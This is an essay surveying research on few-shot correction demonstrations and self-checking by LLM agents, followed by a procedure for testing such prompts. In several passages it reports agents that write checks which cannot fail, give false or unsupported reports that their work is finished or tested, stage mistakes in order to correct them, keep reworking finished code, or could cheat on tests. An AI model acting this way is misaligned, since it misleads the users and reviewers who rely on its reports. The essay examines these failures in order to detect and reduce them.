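The self-checking rounds didn't always help. On a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4.1 graded, three rounds raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 66.6% to 68.4% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 51.7% to 48.2%. The researchers suggest that smaller models drift away from the task without clear feedback on what is wrong. They also think grading against a single reference answer may have penalised good revisions.

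### When the examples get too long

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model losing track of the question it was given. The study mainly examined whether models can write better prompts from records of their own attempts. For comparison, the researchers also put three of a model's own successful solutions in its prompt.

On competition mathematics, the examples lowered the accuracy of Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, from 87.5% to 68.1%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 83.2% to 79.8%. A small Gemma 4 model improved from 67.7% to 77.9%, but without them it had often failed to put its answer in the required format, so the examples may have helped mostly by showing that format.

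The researchers then gave Ministral examples similar to each question, taken from problems it had sometimes failed. These problems needed longer solutions, and the average prompt grew from about 3,900 tokens to 11,100. Accuracy fell to 26.5%, and in 64% of its responses the model gave the answer to one of the examples. With a single example of this kind, the prompt shrank to 3,800 tokens and accuracy rose to 68.5%, still well below the score with no examples.

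Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length separately from quality by rewriting test questions so that the same method would solve them, then using these with their solutions as examples. One such example raised accuracy considerably. Repeating it raised accuracy a little more at first, but with enough repetitions accuracy fell below the score with no examples. Since the repeated text was all from a good example, the added length must have caused the drop.

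Replacing the examples with short written lessons removed the harm for Ministral. It scored between 87.4% and 88.5%, depending on which lessons were selected, about the same as with no help. On a simple lookup task, though, Qwen3-8B did better with full examples (46.1%) than with lessons (37.7%) or neither (31.3%), so turning examples into lessons can evidently lose something useful.

The study also tested agents on AppWorld. Three examples raised the success rates of all three models by only 1.4 to 2.0 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Gupta and colleagues gained far more from a well-matched trajectory. Zhang and colleagues chose their examples at random, and their basic prompt already explained the rules of the environment, so the examples had less to add.

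These tests used the ordinary instruction-following version of Ministral, so its collapse shows that long examples can harm a small model but is weak evidence about how they affect reasoning models.

### Are larger models steadier?

Even a short, entirely correct example can mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 short film reviews labelled positive or negative. They then edited some of the reviews and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say…" and its label from positive to negative.

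With all 32 examples edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The models had apparently learned the reversals as part of the task. Replacing the examples with irrelevant statements such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less. The accuracy of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed in either case.

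Larger models' scores were usually steadier on logic puzzles too. When the researchers added distracting facts to all the examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the hard puzzles fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. The benefit of unedited examples was less predictable. They raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 82.0% to 87.1%, but Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher without examples (87.3%) than with them (85.9%).

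Correction demonstrations that all start from a faulty draft have the same weakness as the edited reviews, but Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that such demonstrations are less likely to mislead a large current model than a small one. Very long examples may still hurt larger models, however, since the 32-billion-parameter model in Wang's study also lost accuracy as the number of examples grew.

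### What the laboratories recommend

The three largest American laboratories give different advice about examples. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, for Gemini models, recommends always including them, and warns only that too many may make the model fit its response too closely to them. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommends starting without any. It says that reasoning models often don't need examples, and that developers with more complex requirements can add a few if they match the instructions very closely. That guide covers o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI now lists it as legacy material, so it may not reflect the company's view of GPT-6.

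Anthropic's position is somewhere in between. Its current guide calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. For reasoning, Anthropic recommends a general request to think thoroughly over a handwritten plan, because Claude's own reasoning is often better than what a person would prescribe. Anthropic has also become more cautious about examples. In 2024, it recommended three to five and said that more would improve performance. It later said that examples aren't always necessary, and that Claude 4 models pay very close attention to the details of the examples they are given.

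Google's guidance is also inconsistent. The Gemini guide says that clear enough examples can replace instructions, but *Include few-shot examples*, written for Google's cloud customers, says that examples should always come with instructions.

Much of the disagreement arises because the guides discuss examples with different purposes. Google describes examples mainly as a way to control format, phrasing and scope, and OpenAI describes them as pairs of inputs and desired outputs. A correction demonstration is meant to change how the model works through a task, and of these guides only Anthropic's covers examples for that purpose. It recommends presenting each example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. The method can include a check, but this layout has no obvious place for a faulty draft. None of the guides gives measurements to support its advice on examples.

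### How much of this applies to agents?

Wang's study is the strongest evidence against giving examples to reasoning models, but its setting is very different from an agent checking its work. The models were small by current standards, and the largest losses came from a test with 30 questions. The questions covered mathematics and science, where a model that copies a wrong step gets no outside feedback. An agent that copies the wrong date format, by contrast, can run the function and see it fail. The study also counted only correct answers, so it can't show whether the examples made models check more, catch more errors or raise more false alarms.

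The `parse_date` demonstration is only a few hundred tokens long, so its length probably does no harm. A complete agent trajectory may run to tens of thousands of tokens, which could be long enough to do harm. The model could copy an irrelevant detail from either one.

Thinking could also weaken an example by putting more text between it and the answer. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary models to infer a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs, and had them recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. The examples contained no reasoning, but a reasoning model that thinks for thousands of tokens puts a similar distance between the prompt and its final answer.

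The training that stops models from copying their past errors may also make them copy good examples less, though this is a conjecture that none of these studies tested. Thinking models resist self-conditioning, and Sinha and colleagues suggest this may come from reinforcement learning. If that training weakens a general tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context, it should make models less likely to imitate careful demonstrations as well as their own past mistakes.

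The conjecture predicts that models will miss a strategy the example lays out in full, which is one of Wang's two causes. The other, copying the example's steps almost word for word, is the opposite of what it predicts. The R1-distilled models learned by imitating R1 and didn't go through its reinforcement learning themselves, so they may have kept more of the tendency to copy. A better test would give one model, such as Qwen3-8B, the same correction demonstration with thinking on and with it off. If the conjecture is right, the demonstration should change the model's choice of tests less when thinking is on.

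## Can a model copy the look of checking without the substance?

A model shown an example of self-correction can copy its headings, its "Wait" and its admission of error without finding out whether its own work is right. The agent might run a check that can't fail, make a mistake just to correct it, introduce errors into correct work, or keep revising indefinitely. No study seems to have traced these failures to the examples in an agent's prompt. The evidence comes from how models check and revise their work under ordinary prompts, the behaviour that examples would build on.

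### Checks that can't fail

An agent that has learned to write a CHECK section might test a faulty `parse_date` like this:

```
CHECK
> expected = parse_date("05/03/2024")
> assert parse_date("05/03/2024") == expected
> print("All checks passed")
All checks passed
```

When a test takes its expected value from the function it is testing, almost any version of the function that runs will pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent relied on a similarly weak check. The agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for faults in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It then reported "All clean." The line it kept can appear even when Biome finds problems, and a later run found a formatting error.

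Some models accept nearly everything they have written. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge their own answers to questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 95% of its right answers but also 85% of its wrong ones, so its approval was little evidence that an answer was right. The researchers then had the models write questions about the facts and calculations in an answer and respond to them without seeing that answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers Qwen accepted to 65%. Across all eight models, the share of wrong answers caught rose only from 55% to 59%.

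Reasoning models often recheck their work, but the rechecks rarely change anything. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a model kept thinking after reaching an answer. Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The thinking after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found that 85% to 95% of rechecks of intermediate results only confirmed those results.

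A high rate of confirmation doesn't prove that a model isn't really checking. If a model is right nine times in ten, even a perfect check will confirm nine answers in ten. A better test is to remove the checks and see whether accuracy falls. Long and colleagues interrupted rechecks when similar earlier ones had found nothing, which cut the output by up to 20% with about the same accuracy. Kang and colleagues stopped models soon after their first few answers and used 24.5% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by up to 2.9%, so some of the later thinking had been useful.

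Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. For the same amount of text, training on solutions with six answers gave about 4 points more accuracy than training on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and corrections for only 0.3. A demonstration full of rechecking might likewise improve an agent's draft without improving its checking.

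A model can also write a good check and not use it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in the early steps of a solution, left a correct self-check in place, and asked for the answer. In one example the model used the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it didn't and got the answer wrong. They also scored steps by how much altering each one changed the model's confidence in its final answer. On a set of mathematics problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were self-checks.

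*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked the probability models assigned to their answers through 1,704 steps it classes as confabulated. The answer never changed, and its probability barely moved in 90% of the steps. A real check that finds nothing wrong could also leave the probability flat, so this is weaker evidence than Zhao's alterations.

### Mistakes made to be corrected

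If every demonstration starts from a faulty draft, an agent that could have written the line correctly might produce this:

```
DRAFT     return f"{year}-{day}-{month}"
CHECK     Wait, I have put the day before the month.
REWORK    return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"
```

The agent appears to have caught an error, but the finished line still accepts 31 February. The agent corrected a staged mistake instead of looking for a real one. An announced correction may also fail to fix anything, since Wu and colleagues found that models often repeat a mistake they have just caught.

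Nobody seems to have measured how often models stage mistakes. This would be hard, because a staged mistake and a genuine one look the same in a transcript.

Some evidence suggests that people would reward the behaviour. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people talk to a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either the same chatbot, a separate "expert" chatbot or a web page then corrected the claim. All three changed people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated the first chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself and about 4.8 when the expert chatbot or web page did.

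The chatbot made a mistake in every version of the experiment. Sen and Lee cite earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none. If people who rate models' answers react the same way, training on their ratings could encourage staged corrections, though this is a conjecture.

### Right answers made wrong

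Here the agent already has the correct function, which reads the day first as the task requires:

```
CHECK
> parse_date("05/03/2024")
'2024-03-05'
ERROR FOUND
05/03 is May 3, so this should be '2024-05-03'.
REWORK
return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y").date().isoformat()
```

Early chat models often copied the look of checking without the substance. Huang and colleagues found that when the models they tested changed an answer, they were more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) describes answers that changed from right to wrong on review and back again in the next round. More than half of the outcomes changed in the first round, compared with 37% when the researchers picked answers at random. The models seem to have treated a request for review as a request for a different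 answer.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) attributes part of the problem to wording, because a biased review prompt caused many more harmful changes than a neutral one. Demonstrations in which every check finds a fault arguably make a prompt biased too.

Samanta and colleagues tested eight newer open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, over repeated rounds of self-correction. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time and then judged whether the answer was right. If it judged the answer wrong, it tried to identify the first faulty step. A program deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left. The process ended after ten rounds, or earlier if the model accepted its answer or could find no faulty step.

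Between 70% and 87% of the verdicts were right in each round, but as the rounds went on, the models flagged more of the wrong answers and accepted fewer of the right ones. They accepted 89% of right answers at the first check, compared with 75% across all rounds.

This could happen even if the model's judgement doesn't get worse with repetition. Right answers that the model recognises leave the loop, so later rounds contain a larger share of the problems on which it tends to reject right answers. If a model always accepts 90 of 100 right answers and always rejects the other 10, it will accept 90% in the first round and none in the second. Samanta and colleagues measured only the answers still in the loop, so their figures can't separate this effect from worsening judgement. Either way, a right answer still in the loop after several rounds is unlikely to be accepted unchanged.

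The loop still did more good than harm, fixing 10.8% of the answers that started wrong and breaking 3.9% of those that started right. As in Tyen's puzzles, though, the net gain shrinks as starting accuracy rises, and at these rates a model that started at 73% would see roughly no net gain. But the rates differ greatly between models. At the first check, the largest model rejected only 8% of its right answers, while the smallest rejected 57%.

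### When most alarms are false

The starting accuracy also determines how far anyone can trust an alarm. Suppose an agent writes 100 date parsers and gets 90 right. Its checks expose 60% of real errors and raise a false alarm on 10% of correct work. They flag 6 of the 10 faulty parsers and 9 of the 90 good ones, so 9 of the 15 alarms are false. If *a* is the share of candidates that are right, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

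share of alarms that are false = f × a ÷ (f × a + d × (1 − a))

With the same check, the result changes greatly as the agent's first drafts improve:

| Right candidates per 100 | False alarms | Real errors flagged | Alarms that are false | Passed work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 42 | 7% | 49% |
| 50 | 5 | 30 | 14% | 69% |
| 70 | 7 | 18 | 28% | 84% |
| 90 | 9 | 6 | 60% | 95% |
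| 99 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 94% | 99.6% |

These detection and false-alarm rates are close to the averages for the terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied. Those agents' alarms were nearly always right because about two thirds of their candidates were wrong. If 90% of the candidates were right, about 59% of the alarms from the same checks would be false. The individual agents already show this trend. Qwen3.5-9B got 12% of its candidates right, and 98.7% of its alarms pointed to a real error. Opus 4.8 got 49% right, and 85.5% of its alarms pointed to a real error.

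A false alarm does no harm if the agent looks again and leaves the parser unchanged. But if the agent breaks the parser after half of its false alarms and fixes half of the real errors it finds, it will break 4.5 working parsers and fix 3 faulty ones. Checking will then lower accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

### Rework that never stops

Suppose every example in the prompt ends in a revision, and the agent has already written a correct `parse_date` that passes its tests. It adds a line to strip spaces, then support for dashes, then support for two-digit years, because every check in the examples led to a change. Nobody asked for these features, and each one could break the function.

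The training experiments by Kumar and colleagues are evidence that one-sided examples lead to needless changes. But their model could revise only once, so the experiments can't show whether it would keep making such changes indefinitely.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how long agents keep going when they are stuck. They gave eight frontier models bug-fixing tasks and introduced faults, such as a read-only folder, that only outside help could fix. In 98.6% of these runs the agent saw enough evidence to know it needed help, but in 33.5% it continued until it had used all 80 allowed steps. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that reached the step limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. This result suggests that agents stop more readily when stopping is an explicit option, although an agent that can't finish its task is in a different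 position from one that keeps polishing finished work.

### What a reviewer sees

Each of these failures can end with the agent reporting that it tested its work. The person who receives the report often hasn't followed the run, and may trust the work more because the report says it was tested.

Such reports are often wrong. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine of the builders' final reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. So an agent's admission that its work failed or is incomplete deserves more trust than its claim to have finished.

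No study seems to have isolated how people respond to the sentence "I verified this". Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) came fairly close in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people difficult exam problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. People who also saw the model's reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers and about 55% of the wrong ones.

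The researchers conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this, since nearly all of the extra acceptance was of right answers, though the study, with 25 people per group, is too small to rule out a larger effect on wrong ones. People judged answers better when they saw arguments both for and against them, accepting 68% of right answers and about 47% of wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who miss a flaw in a model's reasoning still say they trust it highly.

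People react once they discover a false claim. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem. They expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages, compared with 18% in other sessions.

Defenders of checking by example can reply that running a check leaves evidence others can audit. Readers can see that the first check in this section compares the function with itself. A record of `parse_date("31/02/2024")` raising a ValueError shows that the function meets one requirement. A model that only rereads its work leaves nothing but words, and Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Evidence also seems to help people judge answers. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found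 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

This is a good reply, but the evidence has to match the claim. One agent in Yang's collection passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its changes to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try. Both agents had run real tests that passed. *VeeReview* (2026) advises reviewers to open the evidence an agent cites and check whether it concerns the behaviour that changed. Even a relevant test may be too easy. In Luo's study, only about half of the candidates that passed their checks were right.

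Software can do some of this auditing. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and records, along with guidance based on the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they asked the same model to find unfaithful claims without the guidance, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But this kind of audit only compares a report with the record, so it would pass an agent that truthfully reported that `parse_date("05/03/2024")` returned the right date, even if the function also accepted 31 February.

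## How should such a prompt be built and tested?

Experiments support parts of a procedure for writing correction demonstrations, but nobody seems to have tested a whole one. The five steps here are for a developer whose agent writes small functions that import suppliers' files.

### Step 1: measure the agent without examples (supported by experiment)

Before changing the prompt, the developer needs to know how often the agent starts a check, finds an error and repairs it. The replay method that Luo and colleagues used gives all three rates. For a first measurement, Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, each with a reference solution proving it can be solved. Every run should start in a clean environment, because Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history of earlier runs.

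The set should also include tasks that the agent usually gets right, or there will be too few correct candidates to count false alarms. Anthropic warns that testing an agent only on cases where it should do something leads it to do that thing too often. Its tests of web search therefore included questions that Claude should answer from memory.

The developer should also record whether the agent noticed each error its checks exposed. Luo and colleagues did not record this separately. An agent that overlooks a failed test needs a different example from one that chooses tests its faulty code will pass.

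### Step 2: find the weak stage (judgement)

If the agent often skips checking, a single sentence in the prompt may be enough to make it check. One instruction made GPT-5.2 write tests on nearly every task in the experiment by Chen, Peng and colleagues.

If the model already checks nearly everything, the prompt can aim to improve either how often it detects errors or how often it repairs the ones it detects. Rescuing a wrong candidate takes both, so raising the lower rate helps more than raising the higher one by the same number of percentage points. In the first round of checks, Luo and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5.5 rescued about 37% of its wrong candidates. Raising its detection rate by 20 points would increase that to 53%, while raising its repair rate by 20 points would increase it only to 47%. For Qwen3.5-9B, which rescued about 16%, the same gain in detection would give 21%,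 and the same gain in repair would give 30%.

An example meant to teach the model to find errors should show how to choose a test. One meant to teach it to fix them should show how to trace a failed test to its cause and rerun the test after the fix. If the model can't write the fix, a better model will help more than an example.

### Step 3: try an instruction before an example (partly supported by experiment)

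An instruction should come first, because it is short and contains no date format for the model to copy. It should also explain what the check is for. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had coding agents write programs that played video games or compiled reports without the agent's involvement. Each program had to contain checks that would call the agent back if something went wrong. The researchers then changed the environment so that the programs failed.

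Checks that OpenAI's Codex wrote missed 69% of failures in Seaquest, an arcade game, and 95% in AppWorld. When the instructions explained that only a broken check would call Codex back, the checks in its new programs missed 6% in Seaquest and 0% in AppWorld. False alarms on working programs rose from 11% to 12% in Seaquest and from 0% to 9% in AppWorld. Three open models given this explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

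Those checks guard a finished program against later changes, so the result applies only loosely to an agent checking its own draft. It does suggest that examples should be tested against a stronger instruction than "verify your work".

Asking for more checks looks less promising. *Vestrum* (2026), which describes an automated search for better scaffolds, reports a trial in which an agent graded its own work against each requirement. The agent did better on two tasks but failed others it had previously passed, at 1.9 times the cost.

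If the instruction isn't enough, the next thing to try is a short written lesson about the mistake, especially with a small model that long examples might confuse. A demonstration is worth trying when the agent can name the risk but chooses a test that misses it, as Codex did when it used symmetrical data to test for reversed bits.

### Step 4: write the demonstrations (mostly judgement)

Suppose the agent's records show that it misread an American supplier's dates, and its next tasks involve prices and stock levels. The whole addition to its prompt could be:

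```
Nobody will look at your function before it runs on a customer's file.
Before handing it over, check it on an input where a likely mistake would
change the result. Take the right answer from the task or the files, never
from your own code. If the check passes, stop.
```

EXAMPLE 1
Task: read_date(text) turns the dates in orders.csv into YYYY-MM-DD.
Draft: datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y").date().isoformat()
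Weak check: try 05/05/2024, which looks the same with day and month swapped.
Better check: find a date whose middle number is above 12.
> grep -m1 -E "/(1[3-9]|2[0-9]|3[01])/" orders.csv
1007,05/25/2024
> read_date("05/25/2024")
ValueError
The supplier wrote this date, so the month comes first and the draft is wrong.
Rework: change the format to "%m/%d/%Y".
> read_date("05/25/2024")
'2024-05-25'
Stop.

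EXAMPLE 2
Task: total_weight(path) adds up a delivery in kilograms.
Draft: add up the weight column.
Likely mistake: some rows may be in grams.
> tail -n +2 delivery.csv | cut -d, -f3 | sort -u
kg
> total_weight("delivery.csv")
412.5
> grep Total delivery_note.txt
Total weight: 412.5 kg
Both agree. Change nothing. Stop.
```

The opening sentence gives the purpose of the check, following Cao and colleagues' result. A developer should include it only if it is true.

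The agent made the date error itself. Luo and colleagues got better results when they trained a model on repairs of its own drafts than on repairs of a stronger model's drafts, but applying this to prompts is an inference. The example omits the parts of the original run unrelated to the error, because Li and colleagues found edited mistakes more useful than unedited ones.

Both examples take the right answer from outside the function. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written by an AI agent, explains why this matters. If the same code writes and reads the data in a test, a pass shows only that the code is consistent with itself.

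A separate reviewer is more independent. For *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three software services. A reviewer model that had not seen the builder's conversation caught more of them than the builder's own tests did, though in rare cases the reviewer's tests expected the wrong result. Using a model from another company did not improve detection, so a developer who can afford a second call could use a fresh copy of the same model for the check.

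In Example 1, the agent also decides whether the draft or the check is at fault before changing anything. This step comes from the long instruction that Luo and colleagues gave the strong model when they collected their training data. They told the model not to modify its work until the evidence pointed to a real defect, because the test itself might be broken. They also told it to accept only evidence produced after the last relevant change, which is why the agent in Example 1 runs the test again. They did not test this instruction as an everyday prompt.

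In Example 2, the draft passes its check and the agent stops. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained only on successful corrections also learned to change right answers. The ratio of one passing example to each failing one is a guess, and an agent whose drafts are usually right might need more passing examples.

The examples involve the same kind of work and the same tools as the agent's next tasks, but different columns and units. Verma and colleagues found that agents failed when the examples showed a different type of task, while Wang, Liang and colleagues saw models copy steps from examples that looked too similar to the task. Nobody has measured how similar the examples should be.

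Finally, the developer should run every command in the examples, since a mistake in a demonstration could teach the agent to make it.

### Step 5: decide where the examples go (judgement)

The examples can follow the tool descriptions at the start of the prompt. That is probably enough for a task of a dozen steps. On longer tasks, the agent's own earlier steps will influence it more than the examples do, so the scaffold could add one line when the agent tries to finish, such as "Which input from the customer's file would expose a mistake here?"

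Repeating the whole prompt is riskier than adding a short reminder. In Serval's experiments, a short reminder kept a model on track, but repeating the full rules caused new errors. The scaffold should also keep the agent's earlier checks in its history, because Sinha and colleagues' models stopped writing out their reasoning after their histories no longer included it.

### Four versions to compare

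A test of the finished prompt needs four versions, which researchers call arms. All of them use the same model, tools and tasks.

| Arm | What the prompt adds | What a difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | Nothing | |
| Instruction | The opening paragraph | The effect of asking for a check |
| Clean work | The opening paragraph and correct functions, with no checks or mistakes | The effect of extra text and sample code |
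| Correction | The opening paragraph and the two examples | The effect of showing checks and a repair |

The clean-work examples should be as long as the correction examples. If the scaffold adds a closing reminder, every arm except the first should include it.

The most important comparison in practice is between the correction and instruction arms, because it shows whether the examples justify the tokens they add. The instruction must include any useful facts found in the examples, such as the fact that some suppliers write dates with the month first. Otherwise the correction arm could do better just because its prompt gives the agent more information, a flaw that Kamoi and colleagues found in earlier research.

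The examples in the clean-work arm show someone finishing without a check, which might discourage the agent from checking and make the correction examples look better than they are. If so, the agent should start fewer checks in this arm than in the instruction arm. A fifth arm, in which every example includes a check that finds no mistake, would test whether the agent needs to see a mistake.

### Scoring the checks

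There is still little official guidance on testing agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, says many of its recommended practices apply to agents, but leaves problems specific to agents to other documents. One of these is a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

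Hidden tests can show whether each candidate and each finished function is correct. Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST's AI centre, warn that agents can use their tools to cheat, so the tests should be kept outside the agent's environment.

Comparing detection rates is harder, because the examples may also change the agent's first drafts. If they prevent the easy errors, the remaining ones will be harder to find, and detection will seem to get worse. The developer can avoid this by collecting first drafts from the arm with nothing added to its prompt, saving the environment at that point, and having each arm continue from an identical copy with its own prompt. The developer can then measure the effect on finished work with a second set of runs that start from the beginning of each task.

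If an important kind of error is too rare, the developer can plant it. Under the standards in *CatchBench* (2026), a planted error should match a documented kind of failure and leave no other clue to its presence. Developers should report results on planted errors separately, because they may be far too optimistic. Models trained by Wu, Kapur and colleagues recognised staged errors much more often than natural ones.

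The test also needs correct candidates. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) includes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. The reasons for rejection matter too, because an agent that objects to something else hasn't detected the error. In the paper's test, the reviewing model had named the planted defect in 44 of 46 cases.

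For each arm, the developer should count false alarms, correct functions that the agent broke, and tokens used. The developer should also watch output limits, because correction examples will probably make the agent write more. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a limit that mostly cut off work in the wordier arm, which created a misleading difference between the arms.

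It also helps to run the no-addition arm twice. Any difference between the two runs must be due to chance, so it shows how much noise to expect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind between two samples from one model.

### How many wrong candidates?

Suppose the agent detects 61% of its errors with the instruction, the average in Luo and colleagues' study, and the developer hopes that examples will raise this to 70%. A common standard allows a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance (the power of the test) of finding a real one. With separate tasks in each arm, the formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives:

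n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.61 × 0.39 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.09² ≈ 434

The first bracket reflects the 5% and 80% standards, the second is the expected variation in the two arms, and 0.09 is the difference to detect. Each arm therefore needs about 430 wrong candidates. An agent that gets 68% of its first candidates wrong, the average in the same study, would produce that many in about 640 runs. An agent that gets 10% wrong would need about 4,300 runs.

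This sample size assumes one comparison chosen in advance. If three comparisons are tested and the 5% false-positive risk is divided among them, each arm requires about 580 wrong candidates.

Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks are meant for early development, when a change often has a large effect. With 50 wrong candidates per arm, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 61% to about 85%, and would usually miss a much smaller one. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual error estimates become unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

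### What repeated runs add

Running the same tasks several times is an easy way to collect more candidates, but repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents answering GAIA questions. They calculated those values from whether answers were correct, and nobody seems to have published one for error detection.

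*GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction for repeats, which multiplies the required number by:

1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of wrong candidates from each task. If ρ is 0.5 and m is 5, the multiplier is 3, so each arm needs about 1,300 wrong candidates from 260 tasks. Even with more wrong candidates per task, each arm would need at least 217 tasks, and TerminalBench2.1 has only 89.

Using the same tasks in every arm reduces the number of tasks needed, because a task that is hard in one arm will usually be hard in the others. Miller's full formula accounts for this. The table shows how many tasks are needed when ρ is 0.5. Its last two columns depend on how strongly each task's detection rates correlate between arms.

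| Wrong candidates per task in each arm | Different tasks in each arm | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 | Same tasks, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 434 | 326 | 239 |
| 3 | 289 | 181 | 94 |
| 5 | 260 | 152 | 65 |

If the examples help about equally on every task, the correlation will be high, and 89 tasks might be enough. The correlation will be lower if the examples help a lot on some tasks and hurt on others. The developer can roughly estimate both correlations with a small trial before paying for the full test.

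For a fixed number of runs, testing more tasks is still better than repeating each task more often. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks 40 times each, if variation between tasks is about five times the variation between runs.

The analysis also has to treat the task as the unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) based its power calculation on the number of runs, so the calculation no longer applied once the analysis used tasks. The simplest method is to average the results for each task within each arm and compare those averages. Another is to resample whole tasks at random, which the free software library *evalci* (2026) can do.

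### When to stop using the examples

A new model version is a reason to test the prompt again, first without the examples, because the new model may not make the mistake they show. If it does as well without the examples as with them, they can be removed. According to Anthropic, teams that already have tests for their agent can work out a new model's strengths, adjust their prompts and upgrade within days.

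The developer should also remove the examples if they don't beat the instruction by a margin set before the test. A small test can miss a real gain, so the developer should look at the whole range of differences that fits the data. If even the top of that range falls below the margin, the examples aren't worth keeping. If the result is unclear, the developer should default to the shorter prompt, since the model processes the examples again at every step.

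Rising false alarms are the third reason, and how many are acceptable depends on how good the agent's first drafts are. Suppose the agent repairs half of the errors it detects and breaks half of the correct functions it wrongly flags. If *a* is the share of first candidates that are right, the examples improve the finished work only when:

rise in detection rate ÷ rise in false-alarm rate > a ÷ (1 − a)

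For a net benefit when half of the candidates are right, detection has to rise by more points than false alarms do. When 90% are right, detection has to rise more than nine times as much, so one extra point of false alarms would cancel the gain in detection from 61% to 70%.
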